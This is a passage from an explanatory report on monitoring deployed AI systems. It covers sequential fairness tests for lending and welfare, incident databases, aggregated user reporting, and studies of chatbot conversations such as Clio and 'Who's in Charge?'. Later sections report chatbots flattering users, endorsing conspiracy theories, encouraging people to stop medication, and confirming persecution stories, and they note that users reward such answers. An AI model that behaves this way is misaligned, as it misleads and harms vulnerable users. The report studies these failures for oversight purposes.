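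A lender could demand stronger evidence at each monthly check, for example by using a significance level of 0.4% instead of 5% if it plans to check for a year. This controls false alarms but makes real problems harder to detect, and the lender has to decide in advance how many checks it will make.

### A test based on betting

A sequential test avoids this choice because the lender can check it after every case without raising the overall rate of false alarms. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents one for comparing groups. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that a system treats two groups alike, and its running score is like the bettor's money.

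1. Before looking at the data, choose the two groups, the outcome to compare and the acceptable chance of a false alarm, here 5%. Set the running score to 1.
2. Choose a bet, λ, between −0.5 and 0.5, using only the pairs already seen. The first bet is 0.
3. Take the next case from each group and calculate D, the outcome in group A minus the outcome in group B. If the outcome is refusal, D is 1 when the lender refused only the person from A, −1 when it refused only the person from B, and 0 otherwise.
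4. Multiply the running score by 1 + λD.
5. If the score has reached 20 (1 divided by 0.05), raise the alarm. If not, return to step 2.

With a bet of 0.26, for example, the score rises by 26% each time the lender refuses only the person from A, and falls by 26% each time it refuses only the person from B. If the score starts at 1, five pairs with D values of 1, 0, −1, 1 and 1 would change it to 1.26, 1.26, 0.93, 1.17 and then 1.48.

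If both groups have the same refusal rate, D averages zero, so the score does not grow on average, whatever the bets. Because the score also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound follows from Ville's inequality and lets the lender check the score as often as it likes.

Now suppose the lender refuses 30% of group A and 20% of group B. It refuses only the person from A in 24% of pairs (0.3 × 0.8) and only the person from B in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). The fixed bet that makes the score grow fastest is (0.24 − 0.14) / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.26. The logarithm of the score then rises by an average of

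0.24 × ln(1.26) + 0.14 × ln(0.74) ≈ 0.0133

per pair. Since ln(20) is about 3.0, the alarm takes roughly 225 pairs, or 450 applications. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 180 pairs. If the refusal rates were 25% and 20%, the expected number would be about 840 pairs.

A real auditor doesn't know the refusal rates, so they can't calculate the best bet. Chugg and colleagues instead use a formula that adjusts λ after each pair based on the differences so far. The test therefore takes somewhat longer than it would with the best bet.

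The lender can test for different definitions of fairness by changing which people it pairs. It can pair all applicants to compare refusal rates, or only people who would have repaid to compare wrongful refusals, though the second comparison requires the random sample and a year's wait. If a small gap is acceptable, the lender subtracts it from D, keeps a separate score for a gap in each direction, and raises an alarm if either score reaches 40. It can also weight cases that it did not sample evenly, but this makes the test slower.

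Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, conventional tests were occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates of about 50% or more. With a correction, they usually needed more cases than the betting test. The betting test also kept to its false alarm rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. It can still miss a gap that opens and closes again. An alarm shows that outcomes differ, but establishing why takes a separate comparison.

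A later method, from *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), lets an auditor use the results so far to choose which cases to test next and still raise the alarm at 20. Researchers have also adapted sequential tests to reports that people send in voluntarily.

### Audits with limited access to outputs

An outside auditor may only be able to submit test cases and see the system's outputs. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested how much this limitation matters. They audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, allowing a gap of five percentage points between men and women. After each query, the auditor compares how well the results so far fit a gap within that limit and a gap beyond it. The audit stops when one fits clearly better, or after 4,000 queries.

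The table shows the average number of queries before an audit of a standard model ended. A raw score is the model's output before conversion into a probability.

| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions only | Probabilities | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey, share predicted to be high earners | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Older "Adult" dataset, same measure | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
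| "Adult" dataset, share of true high earners identified | 7.5 points | Mostly inconclusive | Mostly inconclusive | Mostly inconclusive |

More access helped most in the first case, and large gaps were easy to find with any access. The last row is more worrying for regulators. With access only to decisions, the audit correctly found a violation in 20% of runs and reached no verdict in the other 80%. A test that used all 3,362 available cases was right every time, so an inconclusive audit is not evidence that a model complies.

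This method also lacks the betting test's exact guarantee against false alarms. Audits of probabilities or raw scores compare group averages, which can be equal even when decisions differ between the groups.

### Telling a changed economy from a failing model

When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. A model that predicts early repayment will then underestimate how many loans are repaid, even if it still ranks them correctly. Xu designed monitors that check the ranking and the total separately. One takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests whether the model's scores still predict which loans are repaid. As in the betting test, it updates a running score by multiplication and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Another monitor tracks whether the total number of early repayments matches the predictions.

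Xu applied the two monitors to loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, and held back the data from January 2016 to August 2025 for the final test. The monitor of the overall number raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one left unchanged. The other monitor never raised an alarm for either model. This suggests correcting the predicted level before rebuilding the model. A separate rule, designed to detect any change in the scores' predictive strength, signaled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018. But that rule has a weaker guarantee, an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm.

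The study covers neither loan defaults nor differences between groups, but a lender in a recession faces the same question. Distinguishing a loss of predictive strength from a change in the overall level can also delay detection considerably. In a simulation of a marked loss, a version of Xu's monitor detected the problem in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A simpler chart took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the overall level had changed.

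### Missing data on groups, and small groups

Lenders and welfare offices often do not record ethnicity, and the law forbids some of them to. If auditors estimate it instead, the classification errors that *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* describes also delay an alarm. With a fifth of each group misclassified, refusal rates of 30% and 20% appear as 28% and 22%, and the betting test needs about 620 pairs instead of 225. The estimates also add uncertainty, which *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) addresses with a method called the dual bootstrap. A lender could instead ask a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity and store the answers separately from the loan files.

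Small groups take longer to test, even with perfect records. If a group sends the lender five applications a month, collecting 225 pairs takes 45 months. A lender that checks many groups also needs a higher alarm level. With ten comparisons and an alarm level of 20 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. Raising the level to 200 lowers that maximum to 5% but increases the expected wait from 225 pairs to about 400.

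Checking one trait at a time can miss harm to people who share two. Imagine four groups of equal size:

| Refusal rate | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Born in the country | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The lender refuses women born abroad three times as often as men born abroad, but separate tests by sex and by place of birth find no gap. Lighthouse Reports could not check for disparities between such combined groups in Sweden, because the data came in separate versions for sex, income, education, birth abroad and foreign background, and these could not be linked. The agency did not check for them in its own procedure either.

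### Conflicting measures and gamed targets

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that bias has meaning only in relation to chosen goals. In the Swedish results, for example, among people who had made no mistake, the model was 2.4 times as likely to flag those with a foreign background as those with a Swedish one. But its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background. Lighthouse Reports notes that governments tend to prefer measures of how reliable a flag is, while civil rights groups look at who bears the burden of investigations. The choice of measure mattered less for women, because they did worse than men on both.

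Training a model to satisfy one measure of equal treatment can make another much worse. The study by Pitsiorlas and colleagues included a model constrained to predict high earnings equally often for men and women. On the "Adult" dataset, those rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but the rates at which the model correctly identified male and female high earners differed by 32 points. The same type of model without the constraint had a gap of 7.5 points on this second measure. An auditor who checked only the first measure would have approved the model that did worse on the second.

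People can also meet a target without helping anyone. A lender that refuses 30% of one group and 20% of another can close the gap by refusing more of the second group. A welfare office can make its flags look more accurate by telling investigators to record trivial mistakes as faults. To make this harder, an outside body could choose the groups, outcomes and permitted gap before the data arrive, and require the raw counts as well as the final ratio. Xu similarly registered the periods, tolerance and hypotheses before downloading any loan records.

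Deployers sometimes justify secrecy by saying it stops people from gaming the system. The Swedish agency refused to publish its fairness results, arguing generally that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. This concern is reasonable for a model's inputs and cut-off, but much weaker for error rates by sex or country of birth. The agency declined to explain how publishing those rates would help anyone evade an investigation.

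## Learning from reports by the people affected

A statistical test detects only the errors that someone has chosen to measure, in data that the deployer usually controls. People who use a system or live with its decisions can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Organisations collect reports from these people in three main ways.

| | Public incident databases | Flaw reports to a provider | Aggregated individual reporting |
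|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Events involving any AI system, mostly from the news | Faults that a user or researcher found in one system | Experiences of one system, from anyone it affects |
| Who filters it | Journalists, then editors or language models | The provider's staff | The organisation that runs the channel |
| What it can show | That a kind of harm has happened | That the system can fail in a particular way | Whether a problem is widespread or concentrated in one group, given assumptions about who reports |

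### What the incident databases contain

Anyone can submit an event to the non-profit AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to index. Its newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828. At about the same time, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 18,935 entries.

The monitor is ten times larger partly because software compiles it and partly because it includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its entries for 10 November 2026 include one about a South Korean official who uploaded photos of 189 people to ChatGPT, but also one about a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years.

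The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes software that draws on a news service processing more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, then check that label against the individual articles. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days. A later article about the same event, such as one reporting the results of a long investigation, will probably appear as a separate event.

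Human editors also affect how many incidents a database records. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and at least 15 of them came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that stories about manipulated election videos had prompted a search through older local coverage. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but the number of entries does not show that Kosovo has more incidents than other countries.

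Even one entry in the database can warn other developers about a failure. The founders modelled the database on aviation safety records, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes criticism that its reliance on the media limits what people can learn from it. News stories rarely contain the technical details needed to explain a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. The database attributed the insults to "distributional bias", a label that would not help an engineer find the fault.

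### Why incident counts are not rates of harm

A rate of harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number exposed. It can't be calculated from a database built from news, which includes only some of the people harmed and doesn't record how many were exposed.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, and the database has to pick up the report. Losses compound across the steps. Suppose 90% of robotaxi crashes get through each step, but only 50% of unfair credit refusals do. The database will contain 59% of the crashes (0.9 to the power of five) and 3% of the refusals. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 19 times as many crashes as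 refusals.

The same work describes how a thinly spread harm can go undetected. In its example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to sue, and no journalist covers the story. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern.

Harm that builds up slowly can also go unreported, because there may be no single event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that such records probably undercount emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. Every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a regulator or a party to a lawsuit.

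Trends are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Suppose the number of people using a chatbot triples and the number of recorded incidents doubles. Incidents per user have fallen by a third if the database captures the same share of incidents as before, but have risen by a third if it now captures half that share.

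Incident counts are also a weak basis for comparing companies. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and a widely used product can produce more incidents even if it is safer per user.

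Reports can also take days, weeks or even months to enter a news database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026).

### Reports sent to the provider

Someone who finds a fault can report it directly to the company that can fix it. Some companies pay for such reports through "bug bounties". The most useful reports include the input, the output, the system version and the steps to reproduce the fault, so the company can start work without waiting for statistics.

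Providers usually handle reports from affected people one at a time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Outside researchers have found patterns across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

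Outsiders often cannot look for patterns in AI flaw reports because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, they cannot analyse reports that stay inside the company or use them to hold it accountable. Legal duties to report serious incidents solve only part of this problem.

Some harms also can't be shown from a single case. A borrower who is refused a loan may suspect discrimination but can't rerun the decision as a different person or see how the lender treated others. Evidence of discrimination appears only when someone combines the experiences of many borrowers.

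### Combining reports about one system

Aggregated individual reporting means collecting reports about one system from the people it affects and analysing them together for patterns. Dai and colleagues add that some results should lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. They knew of no public reporting channel of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The closest model is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), in which US health agencies collect reports of possible side effects and look for unusual numbers of them.

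*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The test flags a group when its share of the reports exceeds β times its share of the people subject to the system. The organisation running the test chooses β, which must be more than 1.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender and 500 later report an unfair refusal. One group makes up 2,000 of the applicants (20%) and 175 of the reports (35%), so it is over-represented 1.75 times. Bayes' rule turns this comparison of shares into a comparison of reporting rates. With G for membership of the group and R for making a report,

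P(G | R) / P(G) = P(R | G) / P(R).

The left side is 35% / 20%, or 1.75. The right side is the group's reporting rate of 8.75% (175 of 2,000) divided by the 5% rate among all applicants, which is also 1.75.

A high reporting rate could mean more harm or simply a greater readiness to report. To separate the two, the researchers define a report-to-harm ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. False reports count towards it. With H for harm and ρ_G for the group's own ratio, the equation becomes

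P(R | G) / P(R) = (ρ_G / ρ) × P(H | G) / P(H).

The last fraction is the group's relative risk, its rate of harm divided by the average rate. The test assumes that ρ_G is at most b times ρ. Under this assumption, a group over-represented at least β times has a relative risk of at least β / b. In the paper's example, no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b is 1.25. A group over-represented 1.75 times therefore has at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk.

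The conclusion depends heavily on b, which nobody can calculate from the reports alone. If the group might over-report by 100%, the minimum falls to 0.875, and the group could be safer than average. The test also can't show that a group is safe, because a group it does not flag may suffer a great deal of harm and rarely report it.

With different assumptions, the test can estimate the absolute rate of harm. Suppose unharmed members of a group report at the same rate as the whole population, and harmed members report at twice that rate. If the group's share of reports is 1.5 times its share of the population, half of its members must have been harmed, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

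Reports arrive one by one, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, including a version of the betting test that keeps a separate running score for each group. With 29 groups and a 10% cap on the chance of any false alarm, a group's score has to reach 290 (29 / 0.1) before the test flags it. A false alarm means flagging a group whose true share of reports is not above the limit being tested. The cap does not cover errors caused by a mistaken assumption about reporting behaviour.

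### Vaccine side effects and mortgage refusals

Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. In the first trial of the method, Dai and colleagues took the VAERS reports that mentioned the condition, in the order they arrived in 2021, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The table shows when the betting test would have flagged the two groups of interest.

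| β | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| 2.5 | 69 reports, 28 March | 259 reports, 11 May |
| 3.0 | 80 reports, 5 April | 302 reports, 15 May |

The younger group came later partly because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until May. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times and set β to 2, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the runs.

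Researchers originally confirmed the pattern by analysing VAERS reports retrospectively, and the test might have found it with less data. But the team already knew which side effect to look for, though they imagine that a real analyst would have learned of it from early case studies. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each group by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

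The second trial used real mortgage refusals but simulated reports. It covered about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders in 2019, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. The researchers simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants and ran each 100 times in random order. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, and that group's true relative risk.

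| Who reports | β = 1.2 | β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 reports, risk 1.70 | 16,425 reports, risk 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 reports, risk 1.65 | 9,977 reports, risk 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 reports, risk 1.65 | 4,629 reports, risk 1.76 |

In one of the 100 runs that produced the figure of 16,425, the test had not flagged any group after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate. Raising β in this way does not invalidate the test. A faster test with a weaker guarantee needed only 60 reports in the bottom row at β = 1.2, but the groups it found had a lower average risk, 1.50.

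The test still flagged groups at above-average risk when the assumption about reporting failed. When everyone who was refused sent a report, one group's report-to-harm ratio was 2.3 times the average. With β at 1.8, the formula then guarantees only that a flagged group's relative risk is at least 0.78 (1.8 / 2.3), but the groups that the test flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.89.

This is encouraging, but the simulation left out the most worrying case, in which applicants of one race are less likely to report than equally solvent applicants of another. Whether people reported depended only on their finances. At least 10% of each financial category reported, which is probably far more than would report through a real channel.

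### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test that compares groups with the average will miss a fault that affects everyone equally. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users began to complain online that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April.

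Neither OpenAI's own tests nor any formal reporting system had identified the problem. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter aggregated individual reports by showing that many people had noticed the same thing. The fault was also unusually easy to share because it appeared in all kinds of conversation, anyone could reproduce it, and the examples were often funny or shocking.

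Many serious faults are hard for the people affected to recognize and unlikely to attract wider attention. For example, a chatbot might give Somali speakers the wrong deadline for benefit appeals. Each of them would see one plausible answer, and most would never learn why their appeal failed. Few other users could notice the error, and a screenshot of a wrong date would not spread far.

Dai and colleagues also contrast the update with accounts on Reddit of people who developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of using ChatGPT. These accounts reached national magazines but did not lead to such a quick correction. One reason is that withdrawing an update is much easier than changing the effects of long conversations. The researchers speculate that individual stories also put less pressure on a company than evidence of a pattern does.

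A provider could detect a sudden, general fault by comparing the number of complaints with a baseline. If users normally send 40 complaints a day about flattery, the daily count would typically vary by about six (√40) by chance. A jump to 80 the day after an update would be hard to explain by chance. The provider would still need to check whether the number of users had risen or a news story had prompted more people to complain.

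### Searching social media for new harms

In October 2026, researchers at Google published a systematic way to find complaints that do not go viral. They used a language model to sort Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, *Move Fast and Mend Things*, 2026).

1. The model read 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums and kept 575,000 that appeared to describe a harm or fear involving AI.
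2. It summarised each of these posts and noted details such as who was affected and how serious the author considered the harm.
3. It extracted short descriptions of the harms, merged similar ones, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
4. It assigned the posts to these categories, so that the researchers could track each kind of harm over time.

Two researchers checked the first step on 100 posts, 50 that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. The model was right about 84 of them. Of the posts it kept, 70% concerned AI harm (precision), and it kept 97% of the posts that concerned AI harm (recall).

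The recall figure is too high for the full collection, because the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept. Judging from the figures, it wrongly rejected one of the 50 rejected posts that were checked. If 2% of the roughly 5.1 million posts it rejected were relevant, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, a recall of about 80%. A single error is weak evidence for any exact figure, so a much larger check of rejected posts would be worthwhile.

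For the final step, the researchers checked 129 category labels on 60 posts and found 89.2% of the labels correct. The two checkers initially agreed on only 72% of the posts, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply.

The method found harms missing from an established list compiled by experts, such as unpredictable pay set by algorithms for gig workers and extra work for employees whose managers impose unsuitable AI tools. It also detected reactions quickly. Posts from people grieving for a discontinued AI companion surged within days each time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, in August 2025 and February 2026. However, much of the material was less serious, and 45% of the posts included ordinary frustration with a product.

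Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers did not systematically test the model in languages other than English, and they left out comments under posts. More than 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting, so harms to society as a whole were scarce. Of the 24 risks on the experts' list, the new categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power.

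Like an incident database, the collection cannot provide a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people had the chance to post. It also records what the people posting believe, and a driver who blames an algorithm for low pay may be right but usually cannot see how the algorithm works. Rowe and colleagues reasonably treat the posts as early warnings that need closer study.

### People who do not report

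The Reddit filter discarded posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool. It therefore could not find people harmed by a system they did not know about, like most of the welfare recipients in Rotterdam whom a risk score had selected for investigation. They may complain about a rude official or a late payment, but nobody will connect their complaints to the software. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that the public often fails to report harms because it knows so little about them. They add that developers and deployers have little incentive to disclose problems unless the law requires it.

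Other people know about the system but are afraid to complain. A family that depends on housing benefit may worry that a complaint will bring another investigation or delay the next payment. A migrant may fear that the office will pass their details to the immigration authorities. Even when these fears are unfounded, they can stop people from reporting.

People may also lack the means to report. An online form excludes those without internet access, and a form in one language excludes many recent arrivals. Someone in a mental health crisis may be unable to describe what happened, and a young child usually depends on an adult to make the report.

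This silence can make the worst-affected group look safest. Suppose the invented welfare office opens a reporting channel for its 20,000 applicants.

| | Recent arrivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Wrongly investigated | 400 (10%) | 800 (5%) |
| Share of those harmed who report | 5% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 160 |

Recent arrivals make up 20% of applicants but only 11% of reports (20 of 180), so the test by Dai and colleagues would not flag them. Their true risk of being wrongly investigated is 1.67 times the 6% average for all applicants. More reports would not help if they came in the same proportions.

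To detect this, the office could have an independent organisation interview a random sample of applicants, including people who never complained. The interviewers would ask each person what happened and whether they reported it, and check the answers against case files where possible. In this example, the survey would show that harmed recent arrivals report a quarter as often as other harmed applicants. The office could then correct its estimates and look for the reason.

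Some problems are also over-reported. A campaign can flood a reporting channel with identical complaints, and a competitor can submit false ones. If a community organisation helps 50 members report on the same day, those members will be over-represented even if they all tell the truth. Analysts should still read their reports but not treat them as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

### What a reporting channel needs

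A usable channel has to deal with each reason for silence separately.

| Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|
| People do not know that AI was involved | A notice with every decision that names the system, gives a case number and explains how to report |
| They fear losing a service | Intake by an organisation separate from the one that decides, and a rule that it will not pass on names without consent |
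| They cannot use the form | Reporting by telephone, on paper and in person, in the languages applicants speak |
| They cannot report for themselves | Reports from relatives, carers, advisers and front-line staff |
| Reporting seems pointless or too much work | A short form, and a reply that explains what the reports led to |

Protecting a person's identity can conflict with checking their report. The intake organisation can address this by verifying the case number, which also reveals duplicates, and passing the deployer only the details needed for analysis. In a small group, even these details may identify someone, so the organisation may have to withhold some of them.

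Each report should record the system, the date, what happened and what the person lost. The form should accommodate problems that developed over several weeks as well as single wrong answers. The deployer can add the model version from its logs. Questions about ethnicity or disability should be optional, and the form should explain how the answers help to detect unequal treatment. To tell whether a group is over-represented among the reports, the analyst also needs to know how many people in each group were subject to the system.

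Who runs the reporting channel affects what happens to a report. Dai and colleagues explain that a provider has the most information and can change the system, but it can also define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. A deployer such as a hospital can restrict how its staff use a product and press the supplier to correct it. An outside organisation is more independent but depends on publicity or legal action, and often on temporary funding.

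The non-profit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. The results suggested that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. FairFare, a project that combines pay data from ride-hailing drivers, had a clearer effect because it contributed directly to legislation.

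Before opening the channel, the organisation should decide which results will trigger an investigation, who will carry it out and by when, so that reports don't go unanswered. It should publish the number of reports and the outcome of each investigation. Individual complaints also need their own deadline, because someone whose rent is overdue cannot wait until enough people report the same problem to trigger an investigation.

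## Tracking what chatbots do to their users over time

A reporting channel works only if someone notices a problem and connects it to the AI system. With chatbots, making that connection can take months. The Observer reported on a man who became severely unwell after prolonged use of a chatbot. He suspected the chatbot but could not make his family or doctors understand him, and in April 2025 he entered a psychiatric facility under Britain's Mental Health Act. His doctors now believe that the chatbot use led to a psychotic episode.

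Chatbot providers usually store conversations, which gives them evidence that families and doctors lack. They can search the conversations for warning signs, but can rarely tell from them what happened to users afterwards. Finding out requires contacting the same people again weeks or years later.

### Studying conversations without staff reading them

Users send a popular chatbot millions of messages a day, many of them about health, money or family. Staff could not read them all, and few users would want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in bulk. Language models read the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of conversations.

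| Step | What Clio does | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract features | Counts the turns in each conversation, and has a model describe its topic without private details | Exact words, tone, and gradual changes during a long conversation |
| Cluster | Converts each description into numbers and groups conversations whose numbers are close | Anything unrelated to the feature used for grouping |
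| Summarise | Has a model read a sample from each group and write a title and summary, then arranges the groups into broader categories | Unusual conversations within a group |
| Filter for privacy | Keeps only groups with enough accounts and conversations, and has a model remove any whose summary still contains private information | Rare problems, and problems specific to a small community |

Suppose a user asks for help with a job application and says that former colleagues are secretly following them, and the chatbot agrees that this sounds likely. If the first step records only the task, the conversation is grouped with thousands of others about job applications, and the summary will not mention the colleagues. An analyst can avoid this by having the model look for a particular sign, such as a chatbot confirming a suspicion, but must think of that sign in advance.

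The privacy filter can also hide rare problems. Suppose it discards groups of fewer than 50 accounts, and a chatbot encourages someone to stop their medication in one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten such cases, too few to pass the filter. A sample of a million would contain about 100, which could pass if the software grouped them together. Larger samples are affordable, since Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81.

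Clio's developers tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can recover broad topics, but spotting a slow change in someone's beliefs is harder. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private information. The developers could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy because Clio produces free text.

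Looking across conversations can also reveal patterns that no single transcript shows. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although each request on its own could have come from an ordinary user.

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations showed

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. They had a model rate 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service for three kinds of risk. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

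| Risk | Definition | Pattern found |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs | Claude emphatically confirmed stories of persecution |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | Claude declared a third person "toxic" or "narcissistic" |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | Claude wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send unchanged |

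Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three risks at the severe level, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers separately rated conditions that could make harm more likely. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, which would be roughly 5,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. The three risks were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

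The study's definitions leave out some effects that worry other researchers. Taking advice does not count in itself, and losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. A low rate in this study is therefore not evidence that people keep the skills they hand over to a chatbot.

Small rating errors matter more when the harm being measured is rare. Suppose that 500 of a million conversations are severe, and that the model catches 450 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 1,450 conversations, nearly three times the true number, and about 1,000 of them wrongly. The estimated order of magnitude is therefore more reliable than the exact rate.

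The share of conversations that are risky also differs from the share of users who have them. For example, users might each have 260 conversations a year, with one conversation in 1,000 being risky. If the risk is spread evenly, about 23% of them will have at least one risky conversation in a year (1 − 0.999²⁶⁰). If it falls entirely on people whose every conversation is risky, those people will make up only 0.1% of users, but each of them may be in serious trouble. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not tell how close either case is to the truth.

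### Why a transcript shows risk more than outcome

A transcript normally ends before the user acts. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a message to an estranged sister may send it, rewrite it or delete it. A reader of the transcript also cannot know whether the message expressed what the user felt. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for harm and treated actual harm as a separate question.

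Researchers found some evidence of harm to Claude users, mostly where users described what they had done. Some had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and then acted on them. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But the researchers could identify these cases only because the users mentioned them, and people who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to express regret.

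To study trends, Sharma and colleagues examined conversations on which users had given feedback between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to them. The people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

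A growing share of personal conversations could produce this rise by itself, just as a system's error rate can rise after launch only because it is used on a different mix of people. Comparing conversations on the same topics would remove part of this problem. A stronger test would randomly assign users to the old or new model during the same month, so that the groups differed only by chance and by the model they used.

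Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. A provider that judges a chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore miss these harms. The finding also matters for training, because providers often train models to produce answers that people prefer. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the riskier ones higher. Sharma and colleagues allow for a more innocent explanation, that many people want to defer to someone else.

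### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI had already tried to connect ChatGPT conversations with users' well-being. According to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reproduced by the MIT Media Lab, the work began with a voice mode introduced in May 2024. The voice sighed and paused for breath, and some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with human–computer interaction specialists at MIT.

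*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, is one of two linked papers published in March 2025. The researchers used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy users were also more likely to report signs of dependence.

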